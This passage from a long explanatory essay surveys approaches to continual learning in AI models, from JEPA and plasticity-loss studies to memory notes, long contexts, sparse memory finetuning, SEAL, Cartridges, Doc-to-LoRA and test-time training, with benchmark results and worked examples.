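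That is a reasonable argument for a better model of the physical world, but it doesn't yet address continual learning. A JEPA removes only the first suspected cause, the token-prediction objective. A developer can still train one on recorded video, then freeze and release it, as with a language model. Further training might even add a difficulty, because changing the encoder would shift the meaning of the inputs to any policy that relies on its representations.

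### Observation, action and a controller

LeCun has since co-authored a proposal that does address learning after release. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that engineers now do most of a model's learning for it by choosing the data, designing the losses and deciding when to switch from one kind of training to another. A child does all this for herself. Given a new toy, she may try it out, watch another child use it, or stop and daydream about it.

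Dupoux and colleagues divide learning into two systems. System A learns by observation, as infants do when they get better at telling apart the sounds of their own language and worse at telling apart foreign ones. It handles large amounts of data well, but it has no mechanism for choosing what data to seek and is poor at distinguishing causes from correlations. System B learns by acting and observing the result, as infants do when they learn to walk. It can find new solutions but needs a great many attempts.

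System A and System B could each make up for the other's weakness. System A can give System B compact descriptions of the situation, predictions of what an action will do, and a reward for visiting places where System A predicts poorly. System B can collect the data that System A needs. Dupoux and colleagues give the example of a robot imitating a person, which has to model what the person did and then practice translating it into movements of its own, quite different body. Sutton told Patel that animals have no basic learning process called imitation, but Dupoux and colleagues cite studies that document imitation in children and several animal species.

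System M controls when each kind of learning happens. It monitors a few signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty or low energy, but doesn't process images or movements itself. Based on these signals, it opens or closes connections between System A, System B and a memory of past episodes. During sleep, for example, it would shut off the senses and muscles and replay memories for the other systems to learn from. Dupoux and colleagues propose to fix System M's rules before the agent's "birth" and leave them unchanged for life, while the weights of A and B keep changing under those rules.

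To find those rules, they would imitate evolution. A set of numbers φ, playing the part of a genome, would specify the starting state of all three systems. Each agent would live through a whole simulated life, and an outer process would then adjust φ to

minimise ℒ(A₀, …, A_K; B₀, …, B_K)

where A₀ to A_K and B₀ to B_K are the successive states of the two learning systems and ℒ measures how badly the agent did over its life. The cost is formidable, since an entire life supplies just one data point for φ. The search would need millions of lives, each with millions of observations to learn from, or at least a million million observations in total.

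Dupoux and colleagues call the architecture a blueprint and report no experiments. They think fully autonomous learning of broad scope is "probably decades away". Other researchers have demonstrated parts of it. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learned a model of each game and planned with it, though engineers set its training procedure in advance. Sutton claimed in the Oak Lab interview that nobody in the field had yet learned a model and then planned with it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the system had discovered itself, which is easier to defend.

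In principle, the design removes the reliance on other people's data and the freeze, but it does not clearly remove next-token prediction. Dupoux and colleagues list GPT among their examples of System A, and describe a language model's training as a long System A stage followed by a separate System B stage. They object more to the rigid order than to the loss. They mention replaying memories and existing continual-learning methods as ways to protect old knowledge in shared weights, but have not tested whether either would be enough for an agent like this.

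### Rewarded networks also stop learning

Sutton himself co-authored the best evidence that a new objective would not be enough. Dohare and colleagues found a loss of plasticity in experiments with pairs of photographs and with an ant-like robot on a floor of constant friction. They ran two further tests that make the result harder to attribute to an odd task.

In one experiment, an 18-layer network learned to classify pictures from the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, starting with five categories and receiving five more at a time. The task gets harder as categories are added, so Dohare and colleagues compared the network at each stage with a fresh one trained from scratch on the same categories. Earlier learning helped at first, but after 40 categories it began to hurt, and with all 100 the continuing network's accuracy was 5% lower than the fresh one's. The continuing network lost plasticity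 even though it used several standard techniques for good performance.

The other test changed the friction between the ant's feet and the floor every 2 million steps, so that the ant had to relearn how to walk. Dohare and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that developers have also used to train language models from human feedback. Averaged over 100 runs, the ant did well until the first change and then did worse and worse. A specially tuned optimiser only delayed the decline, but continual backpropagation combined with a penalty on large weights largely prevented it.

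The units in the failing networks had become less diverse, whether the networks learned from labels or from reward. Under constant friction, most of the ant network's units had also become dormant. A dormant unit almost never responds to any input, so it has little effect on the output, gradient descent barely changes it, and it tends to stay dormant. Sutton's explanation is that training gradually uses up the random variety a network's units start with, which would explain why resetting some units helps. The penalty on large weights often helped too, but with constant friction it made the weights so small that the ant could not commit to good behaviour.

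Byrnes's example of a system that really learns was an Atari-playing network. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents of the same broad type lost the ability to learn good policies as they cycled through a series of Atari games. There is less evidence about on-policy learning, and Juliani and Ash (2024) note in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers had paid it less attention. But the ant learned on-policy and did no better.

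Plasticity also doesn't seem to require a change of objective. Continual backpropagation preserved plasticity in networks that were only learning to predict labels, with no goal or experience of their own. When asked, Javed said that such methods could help language models.

The CIFAR-100 experiment did not test forgetting, because the network kept training on its old categories. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". He proposes giving each weight its own step size, which the system would learn. If a new example produces a slope of 2 for two weights, and their step sizes are 0.1 and 0.0001, the first weight changes by 0.2 and the second by 0.0002. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so learning something new would significantly change only a few weights and leave most old knowledge intact. The system would also keep generating new units and testing whether they are useful.

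Javed adds that a developer couldn't apply this to an existing language model, because the model has to learn its step sizes from the start. He gives Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, as an example of how companies avoid forgetting today. It pools data from many users and updates its model on a large batch, because updating on one person's work at a time would damage what the model already knew. Sutton's solution to forgetting is still a research plan. Sequoia Capital quotes him as hoping to combine the two methods properly "in the next couple years".

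### From tokens to states by degrees

If the objective is only part of the problem, we may not have to choose between keeping and discarding it. In *From Tokens to States*, an opinion paper without experiments, Dubois (2026) argues that a language model is already a very restricted world model. A world model consists of a set of possible states, a set of actions, a starting state and a rule for how actions change the state. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the only action is to add a token, and the rule appends that token to the text.

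The definition by itself does not answer Sutton. Appending a token is trivial, and as Dubois acknowledges, everything interesting is in the choice of token, which the model learned from people. His better evidence comes from a small network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Other researchers could read the full board position from the network's internal activations with over 99% accuracy. Predicting tokens can therefore produce a model of the situation they describe. However, the moves in Othello determine the board completely, while a conversation leaves out most of the world around it.

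Dubois then arranges existing methods in order, from token prediction to JEPA:

| What the model predicts | Training data | Reported gain or cost |
|---|---|---|
| The next token | Internet text, about 10¹³ tokens | The present standard |
| Several tokens at once | The same text | 15% better on a programming benchmark |
| A summary of the text to come | The same text, lightly processed | Better mathematics and reasoning in models with 3 to 8 billion weights |
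| Its own next internal state | Can use the same text | Better planning and up to 3.3 times faster output, but a poorer fit with the transformer |
| The representation of the next observation, given an action (JEPA) | Records of actions and their results, about 10⁹ samples | Scarce data, and no settled architecture |

The approaches in the first four rows can all use text that already exists. In the last row, the supply of training examples falls by a factor of about 10,000, because somebody has to record which action led to which result. The comparison is rough, since a sample of video contains far more than one token. It also applies better to robots than to software agents, which record actions and results whenever they run a command and read the output. Silver and Sutton's programme depends on that kind of data, and an agent in use would generate more of it every day.

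A developer can freeze a model from any row of this table, so choosing a lower row doesn't help continual learning unless training also continues. Researchers who want to replace next-token prediction often have other aims. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) sorts the alternatives into five families. These are meant to fix faults such as poor planning, errors that build up over a long answer, and wasted computation, but not the inability to learn after release.

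### The companies built on these bets

Investors have put a lot of money into learning from experience. A blog post, *Era of Experience* (2026), reports that Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with a first funding round reported at about a billion dollars. Oak Lab plans to stay small at first. Its long-term target is a trillion-weight network that learns continually on 20 watts of power. Javed concedes that this is impossible with current technology but thinks it could become possible in five to ten years with the right algorithms. In the Oak Lab interview, he and Sutton described the company's plans but gave no results.

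Javed expects the first systems of this kind to perform worse than current ones, and thinks large laboratories are too committed to their products to accept that. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* also predicts that laboratories won't risk a new approach while larger language models keep improving, but will quickly try the available alternatives if the improvement stops. Both accounts could explain why learning from experience has had so few large trials, but neither gives a reason to expect it to succeed in one.

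## The case for a frozen model with a good memory

Sutton and LeCun want to train models differently from the start. Other researchers think next-token prediction has already produced models that can learn on the job, because a model trained on enough text can learn from new text it reads. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed this in 2020 by picking up tasks from a few examples in its context window. If this ability is strong enough, developers can leave the weights frozen, give the model a good record of its past work, and every few months release a better model that uses the same record.

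Dario Amodei takes this possibility seriously. In August 2025 he said that continual learning might be easier than it looks, as Transformer reported. By February 2026 he was asking whether it was necessary. In an interview with Patel that month, he suggested that in-context learning might be enough. In another interview he said he was sceptical that models needed continual learning, though he added that nobody knew yet. He thought leaving it out might even help to keep AI systems safe.

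Rough arithmetic makes the idea plausible. At 30,000 tokens of reading and thinking a day, a context window of 15 million tokens would hold 500 days, long enough for most people to learn a job. Fable 5.2's window of a million tokens would hold 33 days. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* puts the growth of context lengths at 30-fold a year. That growth has evidently not continued everywhere, since Google's much older Gemini 1.5 Pro could already hold about 2 million tokens. Epoch AI also warns that very long contexts will be too slow and expensive to use without better hardware and algorithms.

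Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, is more confident than Amodei. He wrote that continual learning is a distraction for researchers who enjoy hard puzzles, and that larger systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". Zvi Mowshowitz argues more modestly that models without continual learning would transform the world even if they stayed at about their present level. That could be true even if notes and long contexts never work very well.

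### Weights plus context

Letta's *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025) gives the idea a simple mathematical form. Letta sells software for agents with memory. It describes an agent as a pair (θ, C), where θ is the model's weights and C is everything in its context window, including instructions, descriptions of tools, retrieved notes and the conversation so far. Over a sequence of N tasks, the agent's average loss is

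L = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ((Cᵢ, θᵢ), Tᵢ)

where Tᵢ is the i-th task and ℓ measures how badly the agent does on it. Traditional continual learning lowers L by changing θ between tasks. Letta would lower it mainly by changing C, while θ changes only when the agent's owner moves to a new model.

For example, in one task from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), agents had to answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews and could run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. The database stored prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods. Halfway through the task, the table names and the format of some columns changed.

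Suppose a coding agent with a file of notes answers five such questions. Its loss on each question is the share of its 15 allowed queries it uses. The first question is about the average price of a camera. The agent uses 9 queries, for a loss of 0.6, and finds that the prices are in cents. Before finishing, it writes "Prices are in cents" in the file.

When the next question about electronics arrives, the scaffold copies the note into the context window. The weights have not changed, but the note changes the model's activations, so the model gives a high probability to a query that divides by 100. The agent needs only 3 queries, for a loss of 0.2. The next question is about books, and applying the note produces a novel that costs 15 cents. The agent investigates, using 6 queries for a loss of 0.4, and revises the note to "Electronics in cents, everything else in dollars".

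Then the database changes, and all prices are now in dollars. The agent relies on its old note, gets absurd answers, and needs 12 queries (0.8) to find out why. It deletes the note and records the new table names, which bring the last question down to 3 queries (0.2). Its average loss is 0.44. If it had started afresh each time and used 9 queries per question, its average would have been 0.6. The notes helped overall, but the agent would have done better without them on the fourth question.

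Letta emphasises the practical advantages of learning this way. If a revised note makes the agent worse, its owner can restore the previous version of the file, whereas undoing a change to the weights requires a saved copy of a very large model. The owner can also move the file to another company's model, and people can read it, which matters for safety. A developer with millions of users would not have to curate training data and repeat its evaluations whenever one of them taught an agent something. In *Panini*, Rajesh, Holur and colleagues (2026) also favour a structured memory in text, partly because trained weights mix knowledge and skills.

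Letta thinks agents need to do more than save everything. A growing log makes the model reread its raw experience at every step, and when the log no longer fits in the context window, a summary can silently drop something important. Letta proposes that agents use idle time to look for contradictions in their notes and turn particular episodes into general lessons. It expects agents to eventually train mature notes into their weights, so it is less opposed to changing weights than the phrase "learning in token space" suggests.

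By June 2026 this kind of memory was widely used, including in Anthropic's Claude Code. Letta sells such memories, but its *Towards agents that learn* concedes that language models "do not reliably create durable context for future tasks", and that a long-running agent's memory can deteriorate as a result.

### Notes that outlast the model

The essay *When Memories Get Good* makes the fullest case that this approach, which it calls "prosaic continual learning", can work without any theoretical breakthrough. After each job, the model would write a few short memories that stay in its context permanently, such as "This company prefers me to communicate in German". It would also write detailed documentation that it could search when necessary.

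The essay says present memories are weak because they are hard to write. The model has to identify what information a fresh copy would lack, which means distinguishing what it has just read from what is in its weights. It also has to predict how the fresh copy will react to the note. Reading notes takes judgement too. Kimi K2.5, an openly available Chinese model, tended to bring up a stored note about apples in unrelated conversations.

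Developers could train both skills with reinforcement learning. A model would finish a task and write notes, then a new copy would attempt another task with those notes. The reward would depend on how well both copies did, with a small penalty for the length of the notes. The author guesses that about 89% of the follow-up tasks should be similar to the original, 10% quite different, and 1% the same task again. The different tasks would teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. The author has not tested this and says the notes might become too dense for people to read easily.

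In this proposal, next-token prediction would give the model its ability to use what it reads, but the pretraining loss does not reward a model for leaving useful notes to its successor. The case for a frozen model therefore supports keeping next-token prediction as a foundation and adding training on reward before release.

The essay also calculates how long such a memory would last, using invented numbers. A model with a million-token window that needs half of it for the current task has 500,000 tokens left for memories. Ten tasks a day with 1,000 tokens of memories each would fill this space in 50 days, while 1,000 tokens a day in total would fill it in 500. When the developer releases a better model, that model inherits the notes and begins by compressing them. The author argues that if releases came every day or every hour, this would be the same in practice as continual learning.

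Frequent releases and notes serve different purposes in this scheme. A blog post, *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, imagines Anthropic training a new model every month on successful Claude Code sessions. It argues that this would improve the model's general picture of the world but not its knowledge of its current situation. A new model might have more general knowledge of databases but no record of which tables a particular company renamed last week. Notes are supposed to supply those details. However, they don't combine what thousands of copies learn separately unless someone also builds a way to merge their files.

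### Eight methods in a changing world

In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere compared keeping notes with changing a model's weights. They define continual learning as becoming more competent as the world changes, and distinguish two kinds of change. The model may meet new domains (the space axis), or the task may stay the same while the facts or data change (the time axis). They tested eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion weights.

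| Method | What changes as the model learns |
|---|---|
| GEPA | The instructions, which another step rewrites and tests |
| ACE | A playbook of notes in plain text, edited entry by entry |
| SFT | All the weights, by supervised fine-tuning |
| SDFT | All the weights, with a pull towards the outputs of the previous version |
| GRPO | All the weights, by rewarding answers that beat others to the same question |
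| SDPO | All the weights, by favouring the model's better answers over its worse ones |
| Cartridges | A trained block of stored activations beside a frozen model |
| In-place TTT | Some weights, adjusted for one input and then reset |

After each stage of learning, the researchers tested the model on every stage. If Rᵢ,ₖ is its accuracy on stage k after finishing stage i, and there are K stages, the measure of forgetting is

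BWT = [1/(K − 1)] Σₖ (R_K,ₖ − Rₖ,ₖ)

with the sum running over all stages but the last. Suppose a model scores 60% on using tools just after learning that and 50% at the end, and its score on finance falls from 70% to 65%. Its BWT, or backward transfer, is then (−10 − 5)/2 = −7.5 points. A similar measure of forward transfer records whether earlier stages help on later ones before the model trains on them.

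For the space axis, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40% during the finance stage, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE's scores fell in the same way, but less severely. SDFT was the only method that ended at or above its starting score in all three domains. The model learned little with Cartridges or in-place TTT.

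The test put written instructions at a disadvantage, so this result is weaker evidence for changing the weights than it looks. Each domain required answers in its own format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero, so instructions tuned for biology could ruin the finance score even if the model had forgotten no finance. The agent also carried one set of instructions or one playbook from stage to stage. A practical memory would keep the finance notes in their own file and retrieve them for finance questions.

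To test how methods handle changing facts, the researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. They trained the model on facts that had changed, then scored it from 0 to 1 on both changed and stable facts. GEPA did best on changed facts, reaching 0.24 in the last month, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO improved on changed facts by 1.6 points on average, and by 6.2 in the best month, without a matching loss on stable facts.

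The researchers then removed edits that only altered wording or format and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. Most of the conflict between learning new facts and keeping old ones disappeared. SDFT no longer reduced accuracy on stable facts, though it didn't learn the changed ones either. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 on changed facts in the last month, compared with 0.17 for SDPO's untrained starting point. The revised evaluation seems more reliable, and it supports a modest advantage for learning from reward.

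Different methods did best when the data drifted more slowly. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Its accuracy began at about 50%. GEPA, ACE and GRPO all got worse at predicting later years, probably because they learned chance patterns in the current year. SDFT's accuracy on later years climbed to about 62%, but this figure is less reliable because few later years remained to test by then. Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58% on both past and future years, even though the underlying model was frozen. So a frozen model with a memory can do well here, but this memory consisted of trained activations that people can't read.

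In the last test, agents carried out chains of steps in a copy of Gmail, where each step depended on the one before. For instance, an agent had to create a label, rename it, and attach it to a particular email. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-weight model had failed every chain longer than one step, but it completed 40% of three-step chains after fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts. Notes and weight changes both helped, but with either one the agents still completed almost no ten-step chains. Because the two models differ in size, these results don't show which method is better.

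The researchers conclude that written instructions alone are not enough in most of these settings. They also warn against treating the results as a ranking, since larger models or models that reason before answering might behave differently. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that notes will become useful as models become clever enough to write them, so a model with 8 billion weights is a poor test of that prediction.

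### Comparing an agent with its own fresh start

Asawa and colleagues tested much stronger models. Most benchmarks tell us little about learning, because an agent that knows more to begin with also scores higher. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that they rarely test whether an agent accumulates knowledge from one episode to the next. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each agent twice on the same problems, once with access to its earlier experience and once starting afresh, and calculated

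normalised gain = (r_with − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh)

where r is the average reward and r_max the highest possible. For the agent with the file of notes described earlier, reward is the share of queries saved, so it scores 0.56 with its notes and 0.40 without them. Its gain is 0.16/0.60, or about 27% of the possible improvement.

The benchmark has six kinds of work, including database queries, software engineering, sales forecasts and poker. In each, the agent can discover a hidden pattern that pretraining could not have taught it. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context window, gained 25.4%. With a notepad instead, the same model gained 18.2%, and its absolute performance was much lower.

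More elaborate memories did not generally help. With GPT-5.4, ACE gained 8.6% at $62.80 per run, while the full history gained 20.1% at $18.40. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats systems built to manage memory, which is fair except in two cases. Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, gained 20.2% with GPT-5.4, about the same as the full history. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 9.4% with a notepad and 6.2% with its full history.

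Overall, these results favour long contexts over notes, probably because an agent writing a note has to decide what will matter before seeing the next problem, while a full record keeps everything. Agents also often held on to an early mistake after feedback had shown it to be wrong, as the imaginary agent did after the database changed. Some systems, including GPT-5.4 with its full history, carried over almost nothing useful after such a change and improved only by learning the new situation afresh.

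Developers may also have designed these memories for the wrong tasks. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *MemGym* that most memory benchmarks test whether a chatbot remembers personal details, and that systems developed for them transfer poorly to programming and using websites. Better systems are certainly possible. But Asawa and colleagues didn't test any systems that change the model's weights, so we can't tell from their results whether such systems would have learned more.

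### Douglas's forecast at the end of 2026

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is the most recent large test relevant to Sholto Douglas's forecast of a satisfying solution within 2026. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks for it. Each task is a series of five assignments in one job, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one task, the agent works for a team that uses an old processor design. It first identifies which later bug fixes affect the team's chips. In later assignments, it uses that list to test a faulty counter, adapt a fix, check the chip's security and write a notice for customers.

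All the systems had frozen weights and carried memories and skills from one task to the next. Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 did best. Given feedback after a failure and one chance to revise, it passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished all five assignments in 23.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2%. Across 17 combinations of model and scaffold, the median gain from the feedback and second attempt was only 5.3 percentage points.

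It is hard to tell how much of this is a failure to learn. An agent that learned nothing and had a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about 46% of all assignments and finish about 24% of the tasks, which is close to the best system's results. But the assignments get harder within each task, so a steady pass rate could hide some learning. To pass an assignment, the agent must also meet every requirement, and there are about 27 on average. With an independent 98% chance of meeting each one, it would still fail about 42% of the time.

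Even so, with the year almost over, Douglas's forecast looks unlikely to come true. Agents with memory are in common use, and someone with modest expectations might call that satisfying, but Patel wanted an assistant that improves over months as his human editors do. None of these tests runs that long, and over the shorter periods they cover, agents miss most of the possible improvement.

### Material that has to be understood together

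Notes are most useful when a later task depends on one or two facts from them. Much skilled work depends on many new facts at once, and critics think models handle this badly when the facts are only in the context. *Long context*, a page of technical notes, lists questions that models tend to answer poorly when the context is very long, including which theme connects everything in a discussion and what a user has assumed without saying so. No single passage contains the answer, so the model can't look it up.

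Byrnes's thought experiment about a textbook on an unknown science is an extreme version of this problem. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that in-context learning probably recombines representations a model already has, whereas changing the weights could create new ones. This explanation would also apply to less exotic material.

Asawa and colleagues tested agents on ordinary work, including a task in which they had to draw conclusions from a series of medical studies where other factors obscured the real causes. Experts confirmed that an agent could learn the underlying pattern from the series, but no system did. The agents seemed to follow misleading correlations instead. They may have failed because of poor statistical judgement rather than because they relied on context, and a model with changing weights might have made the same mistakes.

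A reader of *When Memories Get Good* objected that human experts differ from beginners because their knowledge has become part of how they think, and that someone who relies too heavily on notes never reaches that point. The author replied that people may need long-term memory only because they can keep so few things in mind at once. A person reads perhaps ten words a second, while a model can take in something like 100,000, so reading a note may be closer to remembering for a model.

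The author's other reply is that most jobs don't require founding a new science. A company mainly needs its AI system to know particular things, such as its customers, rules and past mistakes, and the next release can supply any increase in general intelligence. Notes would fail only if the job involved several books' worth of new material that the model had to hold in mind instead of looking up, the material accumulated faster than context windows grew, and later models couldn't compress it.

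That seems unlikely for a model that answers a company's phones. It is more plausible for one that maintains a large private codebase, where a change in one file can break something in another. Asawa and colleagues included a codebase task in their benchmark, and the top-scoring system overall improved very little on that task with experience, even with its whole history in context.

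## Methods that keep changing the weights after release

If an agent can't learn enough from notes or a long context, its developer could keep training it after release. Several research groups start from an ordinary pretrained model and look for better ways to change its weights. Their methods differ in which weights they change, what they train the model on, and how often they update it.

The obvious method is to fine-tune the model on each new text with the loss from pretraining, but the model may learn little from the text or forget much of what it knew. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on single passages from a reading test, then asked it about each passage without showing the passage. Training raised accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer et al., 2025) trained a smaller model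 on a thousand trivia facts, one after another. The model learned many of them, but its score on a different set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89%.

### Changing a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues attribute forgetting to every task sharing the same weights. In a standard transformer, every token passes through the same feedforward layers, which process each token separately. To reduce forgetting, Lin and colleagues replaced the middle feedforward layer in a model with 1.3 billion weights with a memory layer, which has a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key, used for finding it, and a value, which is a list of 1,024 numbers. For each token, the layer looks up the few dozen slots whose keys match best and outputs a weighted average of their values.

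Training only the slots that a new text uses still causes forgetting, because some of those slots help with grammar or other general matters. Lin and colleagues therefore rank the slots with a formula from document search:

score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] × log[(N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1)]

Here c(i) is how often the new batch of text uses slot i, N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary pretraining text (1,000 in the experiments), and nᵢ is the number of those batches that use slot i at least once.

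Suppose a batch about a swimmer's drug ban makes 10,000 lookups. One slot accounts for 200 of them, but 999 of the 1,000 ordinary batches use it too. Its score is 0.02 × log(1001/1000), or about 0.00002. Another slot accounts for only 50 lookups, but just 9 ordinary batches use it, so its score is 0.005 × log(1001/10), or about 0.023. The second slot ranks far higher, although this batch uses it less. Gradient descent then changes only the values in the top-scoring slots.

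When training changed 500 slots at each step, the model learned the thousand trivia facts at least as well as with full fine-tuning. Its score on the other questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% for full fine-tuning and 71% for LoRA, a popular method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. Part of the advantage came from a simpler optimiser, but changing only those slots still caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same optimiser.

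The table doesn't seem to fill up quickly. In a second experiment, the model read 1,824 passages and changed 10,000 slots for each, or about 18 million changes in a table of a million slots. Many slots must have changed repeatedly, yet the model answered questions about the passages as well as the competing models did and forgot much less.

Lin and colleagues concede that a searchable store of text would be enough for isolated facts. They are more interested in skills such as programming, where it is hard to know what to look up, but they haven't tested the method on skills. Their model also had its memory layer from the start of pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) instead adds memory layers to already pretrained models, and again reports fast learning with little forgetting.

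The method still trains the model with next-token prediction on each new statement, and changes only which weights the training can update.

### Models that write their own lessons

Zweiger and colleagues instead changed the training text. In their system, SEAL, the model learns to write its own. It reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", typically a list of the passage's implications. Ordinary fine-tuning on the self-edit, through a LoRA patch, updates the model, which then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

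SEAL uses an outer loop to train the model to write better lists, called self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five self-edits, and the training program tests each one separately. It then trains the model to write more like the one that improved its answers most. After two rounds, accuracy on new passages reached 47.0%, compared with 39.7% using self-edits from the same model before this training and 46.3% using self-edits from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. When the model had to absorb 200 passages at once, SEAL's accuracy was 43.8%.

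A self-edit can also specify training settings. In a test on visual puzzles, a model with a billion weights chose how to vary the examples, how fast to learn and how long to train. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before the outer loop and 0% without any training. However, Zweiger and colleagues had picked a small set of puzzles that could be solved with well-chosen settings, and the best human-designed settings solved all of them.

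SEAL's inner loop applies the next-token loss to the self-edit, and its outer loop applies the same loss to the self-edits that worked. Reward only determines which self-edits the outer loop trains on. SEAL therefore still relies on gradient descent, unlike the model in the preprint by Fan, Liu and colleagues.

SEAL does not solve continual learning. When Zweiger and colleagues applied one self-edit after another, the model gradually got worse on the earlier passages, though it did not collapse. The outer loop is also slow, because judging each self-edit means training and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Judging five self-edits for each of 50 passages, one at a time, would take two to three hours. Each practice passage also needs questions with known answers, and most of the text a deployed model reads doesn't come with them.

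### Copying the effect of an open document

A model usually answers better with a document in its context window than after fine-tuning on it. Context distillation uses the first condition to teach the second. The teacher is the model with the document open, the student is the same model without it, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss at each token is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log[P(v) / Q(v)]

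where P is the teacher's probability for each possible next token v and Q is the student's. Suppose the document explains that a shop stores camera prices in cents. At the relevant point in an answer, the teacher gives "cents" a probability of 0.9 and "dollars" 0.1, while the student gives 0.3 and 0.7. The loss is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79, and it reaches zero when the student agrees with the teacher. Next-token loss would instead push the student towards certainty about whichever word happened to be in the text.

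*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich et al., 2025) uses this loss without changing the model's weights. As a transformer reads, it stores a key and a value for every token at every layer, which it uses to process later tokens. In a model with 70 billion weights, this store takes up 84 GB for a single context of 128,000 tokens. A Cartridge is a much smaller store of the same kind. It begins as the keys and values of a document's first few hundred or thousand tokens, and gradient descent then adjusts them until they can replace the keys and values of the whole document.

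Eyuboglu and colleagues first trained Cartridges to predict the document's own text. The model could then recite the document almost perfectly but was poor at other questions about it. They got much better results by giving the model sections of the document and having it write requests for a summary, a fact or a practical use, then answer them. In long-context tests on models with 3 and 8 billion weights, Cartridges trained by distillation on these conversations matched the performance of having the full document in context, while using 38.6 times less memory on average.

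In one test, a model with a context window of 128,000 tokens translated from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a textbook of 484,000 tokens. It translated better with a Cartridge made from the whole book than with as much of the book as fit in its window. Two Cartridges made separately, for instance from the annual reports of two companies, could also be used together without further training.

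Eyuboglu and colleagues also trained LoRA patches the same way. As the patches got larger, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam unrelated to the document, fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With Cartridges of similar sizes, it fell only to 54.3%. Leaving the weights alone seems to protect what the model already knows. But making a Cartridge for the larger model took about half an hour on eight high-end processors, so the method suits documents that people consult many times.

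Doc-to-LoRA avoids this cost by training a second network to do the distilling. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, applied it to a model with 2 billion weights. The frozen model reads a document, and the second network, with 309 million weights of its own, turns the resulting activations into a LoRA patch for each layer:

W′ = W + αBA

W is the layer's original table of weights, α is a scaling factor, and B and A are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain about 82,000, or 0.5% as many. The second network trains on a vast number of documents, with questions about each, using the distillation loss above until its patches make the model answer as if the document were in its context.

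The patches take less than a second to make. On a sample of 100 reading passages, the patched model achieved 86.6% of the score it gets when it can read the passage. Ordinary distillation with 100 practice questions took over ten minutes per passage and achieved 65%. Charakorn and colleagues expect that ordinary distillation would score higher with hundreds or thousands of questions, but would take much longer. In a simpler test, the patches could store a four-digit number hidden in 40,000 tokens of text, five times what the model could read at once.

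Distillation makes the effect of a document last, but it probably can't make the model understand the document better, because in both methods the teacher is the frozen model with some text in its context window. If Byrnes is right that such a model can't follow a textbook on an unknown science, distillation would just store the model's misunderstandings more efficiently. A developer might get around this by distilling one chapter at a time, so that the model reads chapter two with chapter one already in its weights. But Cartridges and Doc-to-LoRA both process the sections of a long document separately, so neither tests this idea.

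### Training while reading

Test-time training does change the model between one part of a text and the next. In the version by Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, the model reads 1,000 tokens, predicts each from those before it, and takes a gradient step on its errors. It then reads the next 1,000 tokens with the updated weights. In symbols,

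Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (1/b) Σₜ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

where Wᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights before batch i, b is the number of tokens in the batch, ℓₜ is the next-token loss on token t, and η is the step size. Over 128,000 tokens, the model makes 128 such updates in a row, each starting from the result of the last. Byrnes argued that a frozen transformer has no practical way to reproduce a long series of changes like this.

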